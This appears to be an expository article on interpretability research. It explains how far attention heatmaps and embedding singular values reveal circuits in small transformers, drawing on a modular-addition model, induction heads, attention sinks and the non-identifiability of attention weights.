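# Attention patterns and embedding singular values as evidence of circuits in small transformers

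## Small transformers, circuits and kinds of evidence

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and scores every token that might come next. Large language models are transformers with dozens of layers. Researchers also train transformers with only one or two layers on tasks such as arithmetic, to try to work out exactly how the trained network arrives at its answers. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation.

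People who have just trained a small transformer tend to look at two plots first. One is a heatmap of an attention pattern, the table of weights that shows how much each position in the sequence draws from each earlier position. The other compares the singular values of the embedding matrix with those of a random matrix of the same size. The embedding matrix is the learned table with one row of numbers for each input token. A matrix decomposes into perpendicular directions, and each singular value is the strength of one of them. Both plots take very little work to make, and both often contain striking structure, such as stripes across the heatmap or a few singular values far above the rest.

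Researchers have long argued about how much attention patterns reveal about a model's circuit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how the arrival of transformers led to a series of attention-visualisation studies, and then to a dispute over whether attention was enough to explain what happens inside a model. The question is much easier to address in a model whose algorithm is already known.

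### A model that adds modulo 113

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies the best-known such model, which does modular addition. Given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, the model outputs the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the correct output is 37. The input is three tokens, "a b =", and the model's answer is its prediction at the equals sign.

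The model is a one-layer transformer. Its internal vectors have 128 entries (the model's width), it has four attention heads of size 32, and its MLP, the layer that acts on each position separately, has 512 neurons. It has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step in most larger transformers that would complicate the equations. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, about 3,800 pairs, for 40,000 passes through that set, and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training.

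### One input, step by step

Number the positions 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 2 for "=". The model first looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix and adds a second learned vector that marks the position:

$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E\, t_i + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place, so multiplying by $W_E$ picks out that token's entry. (In this equation, the table has a column per token instead of a row.) The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with components affecting one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

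Next come the attention heads, the only place where information moves between positions. Each head has four learned matrices. At the equals sign, head $j$ computes a query $q = W_Q^j x_2^{(0)}$, and at every position it computes a key $k_i = W_K^j x_i^{(0)}$. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

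$$A_i^j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{e^{\,q \cdot k_0} + e^{\,q \cdot k_1} + e^{\,q \cdot k_2}}$$

(Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which the formula leaves out.) These three weights are the row of the attention pattern that matters for the answer. The head then computes a value $W_V^j x_i^{(0)}$ at each position, averages the values with the weights $A_i^j$, and multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O^j$. All four heads work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream:

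$$x^{(1)} = x_2^{(0)} + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j \sum_i A_i^j\, x_i^{(0)}$$

From here on only the equals position counts. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it on if it is positive, or outputs zero if it is not (the ReLU function). The neurons' outputs go back into the stream through another matrix, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into 113 scores, the logits, one for each possible answer:

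$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\, x^{(1)} + b_{in}), \qquad x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{out}\, n, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\, x^{(2)}$$

The model's answer is the one with the highest logit. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7. The trained model has a test loss of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

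The four matrices of a head always occur in pairs. The score between the equals sign and position $i$ is $x_2^T W_Q^T W_K x_i$, so the query and key matrices matter only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$. This product is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. What the head copies from an attended position depends only on $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it reads there and writes elsewhere. A heatmap of attention weights shows the output of the QK circuit but does not show the OV circuit.

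### Numbers as angles

The trained model represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. On a clock face with 113 hours, a hand that starts at 100 and moves forward 50 hours passes the top and stops at 37. This wrap-around, which makes modular addition awkward for ordinary arithmetic, happens automatically on a circle.

The model keeps several such clocks. On the clock with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so that counting up by one moves the hand $k$ places round the dial. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of that angle for each input. Call the angles of the two inputs $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, so that the sum $a + b$ sits at the angle $\alpha + \beta$. The attention heads and the MLP combine the cosines and sines according to the school identities

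$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The right-hand sides contain products of a term that depends on $a$ and a term that depends on $b$. Adding vectors in the residual stream can't produce these products, but the model's non-linear steps can, namely the softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values, and the ReLU. In the last step, the model gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the model's frequencies $w_k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the right answer.

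A single frequency could in principle identify the correct answer, but the margin can be very small. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. Adding the two cosines gives the correct answer a score of 2 and the wrong one about 0. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five of these key frequencies. Four more runs from different random starting weights used three or four each, and the frequencies varied between runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to the random initial weights. The representation also doesn't depend on attention. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared a transformer with two networks without attention heads, all trained on addition modulo 97, and found embeddings concentrated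 on a few frequencies in all three.

The model first memorises its training pairs and fails on nearly all the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbs to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this long delay between memorising and generalising "grokking".

### What a circuit claim has to state

The word "circuit" entered this literature from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature may be a single neuron or a combination of neurons. In one example, a neuron that detects cars takes input from earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Its input weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

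That description has everything a circuit claim needs: the components, what each one computes, and how they connect. In the claim about modular addition, which has the same form, the embedding supplies sines and cosines at the key frequencies, heads and neurons form the products, and the matrices after the neurons turn the result into logits. "Head 0 has a striped attention pattern" and "the embedding has ten large singular values" are not yet circuit claims, because each describes one part of the model without specifying what that part is for.

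Olah and colleagues argue that circuit claims are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### Three kinds of evidence

The weakest support for a circuit claim is an observed regularity. Plotting a model's attention weights, neuron outputs or logits over all inputs will reveal some pattern that looks too orderly for chance. In the modular-addition model, everything from the embedding to the logits is periodic. Nanda and colleagues found this periodicity first and it led them to the algorithm, but they classify it as "Suggestive evidence". Their caution is sensible, because the later parts of the model make significant use of only five of the six frequencies that stand out in the embedding. The singular values of an embedding are the same kind of evidence. Although they come from the weights, they describe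 one matrix by itself and don't show how the rest of the model uses it.

Multiplying the weight matrices along a path gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that the model barely uses the route by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP, so the logits are approximately $W_L\, n$, where $W_L = W_U W_{out}$ and $n$ is the vector of neuron activations. $W_L$ maps 512 neurons to 113 logits and could have rank 113, but ten directions account for nearly all of it: a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They then projected the neuron activations onto each of the ten directions and got, to a good approximation, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, with over 90% of the variance explained in every case. These results are much stronger evidence than a pattern alone because they identify both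 what the neurons output and what the next matrix does with it.

For fixed attention weights, the input to each neuron is a linear function of the embeddings, and composed matrices such as $W_{in} W_O^j W_V^j W_E$ describe it completely. Everything after the neurons is also linear. But the ReLU is not, so the method has to analyze the two linear parts separately and use real activations to check how they connect. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a head may have no weight on some token because another head already attends to that token and does the same job, so reading the weights one head at a time can mislead about how the heads divide the work.

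In an intervention, the experimenter changes a component and measures the effect on the output. The usual method is ablation, which means removing the component or replacing it with something uninformative. Ablation can test whether a part is necessary (the model fails without it) and whether a set of parts is sufficient (the model works with nothing else). The five key frequencies pass both tests. Removing them from the logits makes the model fail, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improves its performance.

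This last kind of evidence matters because, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, saying that a circuit "computes" a function or a head "mediates" a behaviour is a causal claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three levels, from lowest to highest: associations (does A go with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. For example, if a layer's activity predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then the refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, since an earlier layer may be driving both the activity and the refusal.

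Composed weights don't fit neatly on this ladder. They are part of the network's causal mechanism, so reading them provides more than correlational evidence, but a strong connection may carry very little on the inputs that actually occur. Interventions also have limits. According to Joshi and colleagues, an ablation that changes behaviour establishes an effect for that ablation on the inputs tested, but does not yet single out one circuit as the source of the behaviour.

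### Why small models

The qualification "on the inputs tested" hardly limits claims about this model, because a researcher can run all 12,769 inputs. A heatmap of one head's attention from "=" to $a$, with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other, therefore shows the complete function rather than a sample of it. The qualification is a serious limit for language models, where researchers can't test every input. Elhage and colleagues, who studied one- and two-layer models of ordinary text, warn that patterns from a single passage can't give much confidence about how a head behaves in general.

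The weights are just as accessible. Judging by its matrix shapes, the modular-addition model has roughly 227,000 of them. A table of every token's effect on the logits through one head's OV circuit has fewer than 13,000 entries, compared with some 2.5 billion for the text models, which have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The algorithm for modular addition can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, say they understand their one-layer models as one might understand a giant linear regression, with no algorithmic mystery left but far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

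That lets us use the model to check other evidence, because we can tell when a heatmap or a list of singular values suggests the wrong circuit. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which takes the same approach to multiplication, calls the addition algorithm fully reverse-engineered, which is true for most purposes but slightly overstated. A single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but the other 79 fit the account less neatly. The cosine formula captures 95% of the variance in the logits. The addition model is also an easy case, which matters for any work that builds on it. Nanda and colleagues note that a single circuit solves its whole task, whereas larger models use many circuits, and bigger ones, on much harder problems.

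## What an attention pattern shows and what it leaves out

An attention pattern describes one head on one input. For an input of $n$ tokens, it is an $n \times n$ table with one row per position. In models that predict the next token, nearly half of the table is empty because no position can attend to later ones. In the modular-addition model, each table is $3 \times 3$, and only the last row matters.

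### Ways of plotting attention

The usual plot is a heatmap for a single input, or a drawing that connects the words with lines of varying thickness. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a widely used tool by Jesse Vig that draws one head at a time, all heads in a grid, or the query and key entries behind a single head's weights. In any of these formats, the pattern on one input fits many possible rules. For example, if a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the 100 in "100 50 =", it may favour the first position, the number 100, or whichever number is larger.

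Averaging an attention pattern over many inputs avoids mistaking one unusual example for the general pattern, but it can also hide variation between inputs. For example, one head might always split its weight evenly between $a$ and $b$, while another puts 0.9 on $a$ for half of all inputs and 0.1 on $a$ for the other half. Both heads put an average weight of 0.5 on $a$, but only the second head's weights depend on the input.

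A plot of one weight over every possible input, such as the addition model's $113 \times 113$ heatmap of the weight from "=" to $a$, avoids both problems, but it can look more complicated than the mechanism behind it. The query comes from the equals sign, which is the same on every input. The score for position 0 therefore depends only on $a$, and the score for position 1 only on $b$. Call them $s(a)$ and $r(b)$, and call the constant score of the equals sign $u$. The weight on $a$ is

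$$\frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{r(b)} + e^{u}}$$

All 12,769 cells of the heatmap can be computed from 227 numbers. The heatmap varies with $b$ even though the head never compares $a$ with $b$, because a higher score for $b$ leaves less attention weight for $a$.

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the query and key vectors from many inputs in one scatterplot, so that queries tend to lie near the keys they attend to. To make the plot readable, it first shifts all of a head's keys by the same vector. This adds the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention pattern doesn't change. Different scores can therefore produce the same heatmap.

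### Induction heads

The best case for reading attention patterns is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text and the text has now reached "D" again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "D" and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

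The pattern is clearest on random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with prediction. The table below shows the idealised behaviour of two heads on a start token followed by the sequence 41, 7, 88, which then repeats.

| Position | Token | First-layer head attends to | Second-layer head attends to | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | start | start | none |
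| 2 | 7 | 41 | start | none |
| 3 | 88 | 7 | start | none |
| 4 | 41 | 88 | 7 (position 2) | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 41 | 88 (position 3) | 88 |
| 6 | 88 | 7 | 41 (position 4) | 41 |

During the first pass, the second-layer head has nothing to match and attends to the start token. From the repeat onwards, it always attends two positions back, one less than the length of the repeated three-token block. With a block of 25 tokens, it would attend 24 positions back. In a heatmap, this pattern appears as a bright column followed by a diagonal stripe.

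Two heads produce the stripe together:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now holds "I am 7" in one part and "41 came before me" in another.
2. The induction head computes its keys from the second part. Its key at position 2 therefore stands for 41.
3. At position 4, its query stands for the current token, 41. Query and key match, and the head attends to position 2.
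4. Its OV circuit copies the token that is actually at position 2 and raises the logit of 7.

Elhage and colleagues call step 2 K-composition, because the second head builds its keys from the first head's output. A one-layer model can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions, not on what came before the attended token.

The heatmap suggested this account, and several further checks support it. The researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated three times and the stripes appeared as predicted. They also measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, by multiplying the two heads' matrices and comparing the size of the product with what random matrices give. The connection to the previous-token head stood out. (A software bug affected this measurement. The corrected version shows that two of the induction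 heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

They then examined eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which copying requires. Positive eigenvalues in the relevant part of the QK circuit mean that the head attends to matching tokens. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had selected these heads for the size of their K-composition, which doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the test could have failed. It isn't conclusive on its own, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

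In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned the description into a test that works on any model. They feed the model 25 random tokens repeated four times and measure how much attention each head gives to the tokens that induction would pick out. A copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head must do well on both measures to count as an induction head.

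They also changed the architecture. In ordinary one-layer models, predictions improve little as the text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues let each key be a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's, which supplies by hand what the previous-token head does:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this ability. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences.

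A replication published with the paper tests how much of each head's effect comes from the pattern visible in its heatmap. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the heads' real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from removing each head this avoided. Perfect previous-token attention avoided 99% of the damage for the first-layer head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The simple explanation of the stripe therefore accounts for most of the induction head's effect, but about a quarter depends on other attention.

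### What the head copies

Heads with the same stripe can use the tokens they attend to in very different ways. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend just as induction heads do but lower the logit of the attended token. One head in a 40-layer model scores 0.85 for matching but 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a text in three languages, it attends to the word whose translation comes next and helps the model translate it. An attention heatmap on repeated random tokens would not distinguish these heads from one that copies literally, because the difference is in the OV circuit.

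The OV circuit can also explain errors that are puzzling from the heatmap alone. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models that have learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". In both cases the head attends from the word before the prediction back to "keep", which is the right word. But what it copies depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" whether the preceding word is "in" or "at". As a result, the model gives too much probability to "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

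A stripe doesn't show how the head finds its target. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different route to induction. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. The final stripe is the same as in the two-layer models, but a different pair of heads produces it. The previous-token head, viewed alone, seems only to gather local context, and its actual function becomes apparent only in the weights that connect it to the next layer.

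### The size of the copied vector

For a given position $i$, a head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each position it attends to:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The heatmap shows the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the vector $f(x_j)$ that it multiplies. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore plots the length of the product, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

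Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi's team found that these tokens contribute little once the vector's length is included. For the separator, weight and length tend to offset each other (rank correlation −0.69). Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length), while attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). So the attention pattern leaves out a good part of how BERT selects information.

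Their most useful test compared word alignments guessed from attention with alignments made by people. They used the attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the word with the largest weighted vector reduced it to 25.0%.

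Elhage and colleagues use a similar plot but weight by the length of the value vector $W_V x_j$, before the output matrix. Kobayashi's version, which uses the length of $f(x_j)$, is safer. One can rescale or mix the entries of the value vector and undo the change in $W_O$, which alters the value vector's length but leaves the model's behaviour and the length of $f(x_j)$ the same.

Neither version accounts for direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, whether they come from the same head or different heads. A short vector can have a large effect if later neurons are sensitive to it.

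### Attention sinks

The cancellation in BERT involves an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little. Sinks are common in language models, usually at the first token. A head might need a sink because its softmax weights must sum to one even when it has nothing useful to copy.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this attention sink in a model with one layer and a single head. The training sequences use 64 different characters. After most characters, the next one follows the letter statistics of Shakespeare, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the sequence repeats the character before the trigger. The trained head attends to that preceding character at a trigger and to the start token everywhere else. The start token has the shortest value vector of all. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU,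 which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to one, removed the sink.

They found a similar switch in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One head in layer 16 is active on computer code but puts its attention on the first token when the text comes from Wikipedia. Averaging over both kinds of text would hide this difference, and a researcher who tested only Wikipedia text would conclude that the head does nothing.

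For some tasks, a sink is unavoidable. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the start token at every other position. The proof is by contradiction:

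1. Suppose the head leaves a substantial share of its weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger.
2. Its output there must be close to zero, so the vectors it copies from those tokens must be close to zero as well.
3. But at a trigger the head needs these same vectors to compute the average, and vectors close to zero no longer carry the information.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. In Ran-Milo's experiments, trained softmax models developed the sink and ReLU models did not.

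The claim that sinks are *necessary* applies to a task that includes doing nothing, and some sinks in large models may have other origins. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have confirmed the predicted small value vectors in several families of language and image models, but that it is still unclear how training shrinks them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that in small models with sinks, the product of the query and key matrices has one singular value far above the others, which is consistent with a single direction that switches the head off. A researcher who didn't know about sinks could easily mistake that large singular value for a feature of the task.

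A sink's weight still matters because it determines how much weight is left for the other tokens. If the weight on the sink falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the total weight on the other tokens rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.50. In the addition model, the equals sign is the only token that never changes, so the vector a head copies from it is constant. But the weight on the equals sign can vary with $a$ and $b$, and this variation scales what the head copies from both numbers.

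### Different weights with the same output

Even a researcher who knows every vector $f(x_j)$ may be unable to work back from the head's output to its weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, give the condition. Let $a$ be one row of attention weights (here a list of weights, not the input number) and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$, so that the head's output is $aT$. Another row $a + \tilde{a}$ gives exactly the same output, and is still a valid set of attention weights, if

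$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde{a}_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

Three tokens are enough for an example:

| Token | Copied vector $f(x_j)$ | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| second | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| third | (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Output | | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two versions differ by $\tilde{a} = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ -0.50)$, whose entries sum to zero, and the sum of the vectors weighted by these entries is also zero. The third token therefore gets most of the attention in the first heatmap and almost none in the second, yet the rest of the model receives the same output from both.

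This works because the third vector lies halfway between the other two. With three tokens, different weights can give the same output only if the three vectors lie on one straight line. Linear dependence isn't enough. If the vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third would be the sum of the other two, but only one set of weights would give each output.

When an input has more than $d + 1$ tokens, a head of size $d$ can always produce the same output from different attention weights. Its value vectors lie in only $d$ dimensions, so some nonzero change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights leaves both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough multiple of $\tilde{a}$ also keeps every weight from going negative. BERT's heads have size 64, so this happens from 66 tokens onwards. The addition model has heads of size 32 and only three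 tokens, far below the threshold. It comes closest to this freedom on inputs such as 50 + 50, where the vectors for the two numbers differ only because of their position vectors. Moving weight from one 50 to the other would change the head's output only through that difference.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention differs more from the raw weights as the input gets longer, and the peak on the separator in the middle layers disappears. But effective attention can include negative weights, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

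However, this argument shows only that other weights would give the same output on one input, not that the head could have produced them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore requires that the alternative weights also be obtainable from queries and keys. A real model needs one set of query and key matrices that works on all its inputs, which is much harder to achieve. Whether trained models reach the same behaviour through different patterns is an empirical question. It is part of a long dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation, which Kadem and Zheng (2026) review in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

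### The rest of the layer

An attention heatmap doesn't show the residual connection, which carries each position's information past the heads in full. That information therefore stays in the model even when a head puts almost no weight on the position it is attending from.

In deeper models, the token labels on the axes also become misleading. The first layer attends to tokens, but later layers attend to residual stream vectors that mix several tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT the original token usually remains the largest single contributor, though its share falls with every layer. Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing by multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers to trace information back to the input. Mondal and Jagtap point out that it leaves out the non-linear activations between layers.

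The MLP can do much of the task without this showing in the attention pattern. In the one-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained on Shakespeare's letter statistics, the head handles the three trigger characters, and the MLP predicts what follows the other 61. On those 61, the head looks inactive in the heatmap, even though the model predicts nearly as well as possible. The attention pattern at the equals sign in a modular-addition model also leaves out the MLP's work. Replacing all 512 neurons with random ones would make the model lose the ability to add but leave every attention heatmap exactly the same.

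## Four attention heads in a model that adds modulo 113

Only the four attention heads can move information about $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign, where the modular-addition model gives its answer. Nanda and colleagues drew a $113 \times 113$ heatmap for each head, showing the attention weight from "=" to $a$ for every pair of inputs. All four heatmaps are clearly periodic and look very similar, even though the heads do different things. Two of the heads multiply waves together, while the patterns of the other two cancel out.

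Averaging each head's attention weights over all 12,769 inputs hides their periodicity. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, plotted these averages first when repeating parts of the analysis on a saved training run. On average, every head puts about half its weight on $a$, half on $b$ and almost nothing on "=". These averages are consistent with addition, which treats both numbers alike, and with four heads that simply take the mean of their inputs. The waves appeared only when Balcells arranged the same weights in a grid, with one axis for each number.

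### Why the patterns are periodic

The equals sign gets so little attention that we can leave it out. On average it receives between 0.1% and 0.4% of each head's weight, and removing this share has no effect on the model's performance. The softmax then has only two scores to compare, $s(a)$ for position 0 and $r(b)$ for position 1, and it reduces to a sigmoid of their difference:

$$A = \frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(s(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

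Here $A$ is the weight on $a$, and the weight on $b$ is $1 - A$. This simplification depends on when training stopped. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) mention in an earlier write-up of the same work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that the model starts to attend to "=" significantly after about 43,000 passes through the training data. They don't know why, and they analysed the weights from before that change.

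The two scores come from the same table. The query never varies, and each key is the sum of a part from the number and a part from its position, so the score for a number $a$ is

$$C[a] = \big(W_Q\, x_2^{(0)}\big) \cdot \big(W_K W_E\, t_a\big)$$

plus a constant for the position. $C$ is a lookup table with 113 entries, one for each number, and it's the same table whether the number comes first or second. Nanda and colleagues drop the position constants. Strictly, the difference between the two constants should stay inside the sigmoid, but a large difference would make the head favour one position on average, and Balcells's averages show no such preference. That leaves

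$$A \approx \sigma\big(C[a] - C[b]\big)$$

The heatmap is periodic because of the values that training put in the table. A table of 113 arbitrary numbers would give an irregular plaid. In each head, $C$ is close to a single wave, $F\cos(w_k a) + G\sin(w_k a)$, which explains between 92% and 99% of the variance in $C$, depending on the head.

The last step replaces the sigmoid by a straight line, $A \approx 0.5 + E\,(C[a] - C[b])$, where $E$ is a constant for each head. The line has to pass through 0.5 because swapping $a$ and $b$ turns $A$ into $1 - A$. The differences $C[a] - C[b]$ run from about −5 to 5, and over that range a sigmoid bends visibly, so one might expect a poor fit. But the line explains 97.5% of the variance. Putting the steps together gives the formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to each heatmap:

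$$A \approx 0.5 + \alpha\,\big(\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b)\big) + \beta\,\big(\sin(w_k a) - \sin(w_k b)\big)$$

In this formula $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, not angles. The last column of the table gives the formula's value for the input "100 50 =".

| Head | Frequency $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Variance in $C$ explained by one wave | Variance in $A$ explained by the formula | Weight on the 100 in "100 50 =" |
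|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.02% | 99.03% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 95.21% | 98.49% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.10% | 99.07% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 92.42% | 97.91% | 0.20 |

Head 0 gives more weight to numbers near one particular place on the clock with frequency 35. It doesn't always pick out the second number, as this one input suggests. If the input is "50 100 =", it still puts 0.98 of its weight on the 50, which now comes first. It doesn't favor small numbers in general either, because its wave repeats about every 3.2 numbers. This input also suggests that head 1 picks out the first number and head 2 neither, but those descriptions don't hold up on other inputs.

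The full heatmap can mislead in another way. A difference of two cosines is also a product of two sines:

$$\cos x - \cos y = -2\,\sin\frac{x+y}{2}\,\sin\frac{x-y}{2}$$

The weight therefore crosses one half along two sets of diagonal lines, one where $a - b$ is constant and one where $a + b$ is constant. Subtracting a wave in $b$ from the same wave in $a$ always produces these lines. The head has not yet computed the sum, though someone who knows that the model adds could easily take the second set as a sign that it has.

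### Replacing the sigmoid by a line

A good linear fit doesn't guarantee that the model can do without the sigmoid's curve, so Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best straight line and ran the model again. The test loss fell about 12%, from $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.12 \times 10^{-7}$, so the model evidently doesn't need the curve.

For head 0, the fitted line ranges from about −0.09 to 1.09, whereas softmax keeps real attention weights between 0 and 1. Nothing later in the model depends on this.

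The test supports the account of how the attention weights arise, but it provides no evidence about what the heads do with those weights, because the line leaves every OV circuit unchanged.

### Heads 0 and 2 multiply waves

Let $m(a)$ be the vector that a head's OV circuit copies from the number $a$, leaving out the position vectors. With the equals sign gone, the head's output is a weighted average of two such vectors, which splits into two parts:

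$$A\,m(a) + (1-A)\,m(b) = \tfrac12\big(m(a) + m(b)\big) + \big(A - \tfrac12\big)\big(m(a) - m(b)\big)$$

The first part is the plain mean. The attention pattern affects only the second part, where it multiplies the difference between the two copied vectors.

In heads 0 and 2, the OV circuit copies almost nothing except the sine and cosine of one frequency, and it's the same frequency as in the head's attention pattern: 35 for head 0 and 52 for head 2. The second part therefore multiplies a wave by a wave of the same frequency. To see what comes out, let $x$ and $y$ be the angles of $a$ and $b$ on this clock, measured from the point that gets the most attention. Then $A - \tfrac12$ is proportional to $\cos x - \cos y$, and the head multiplies this by the differences of the copied cosines and sines:

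$$(\cos x - \cos y)(\cos x - \cos y) = \cos^2 x + \cos^2 y - 2\cos x \cos y$$

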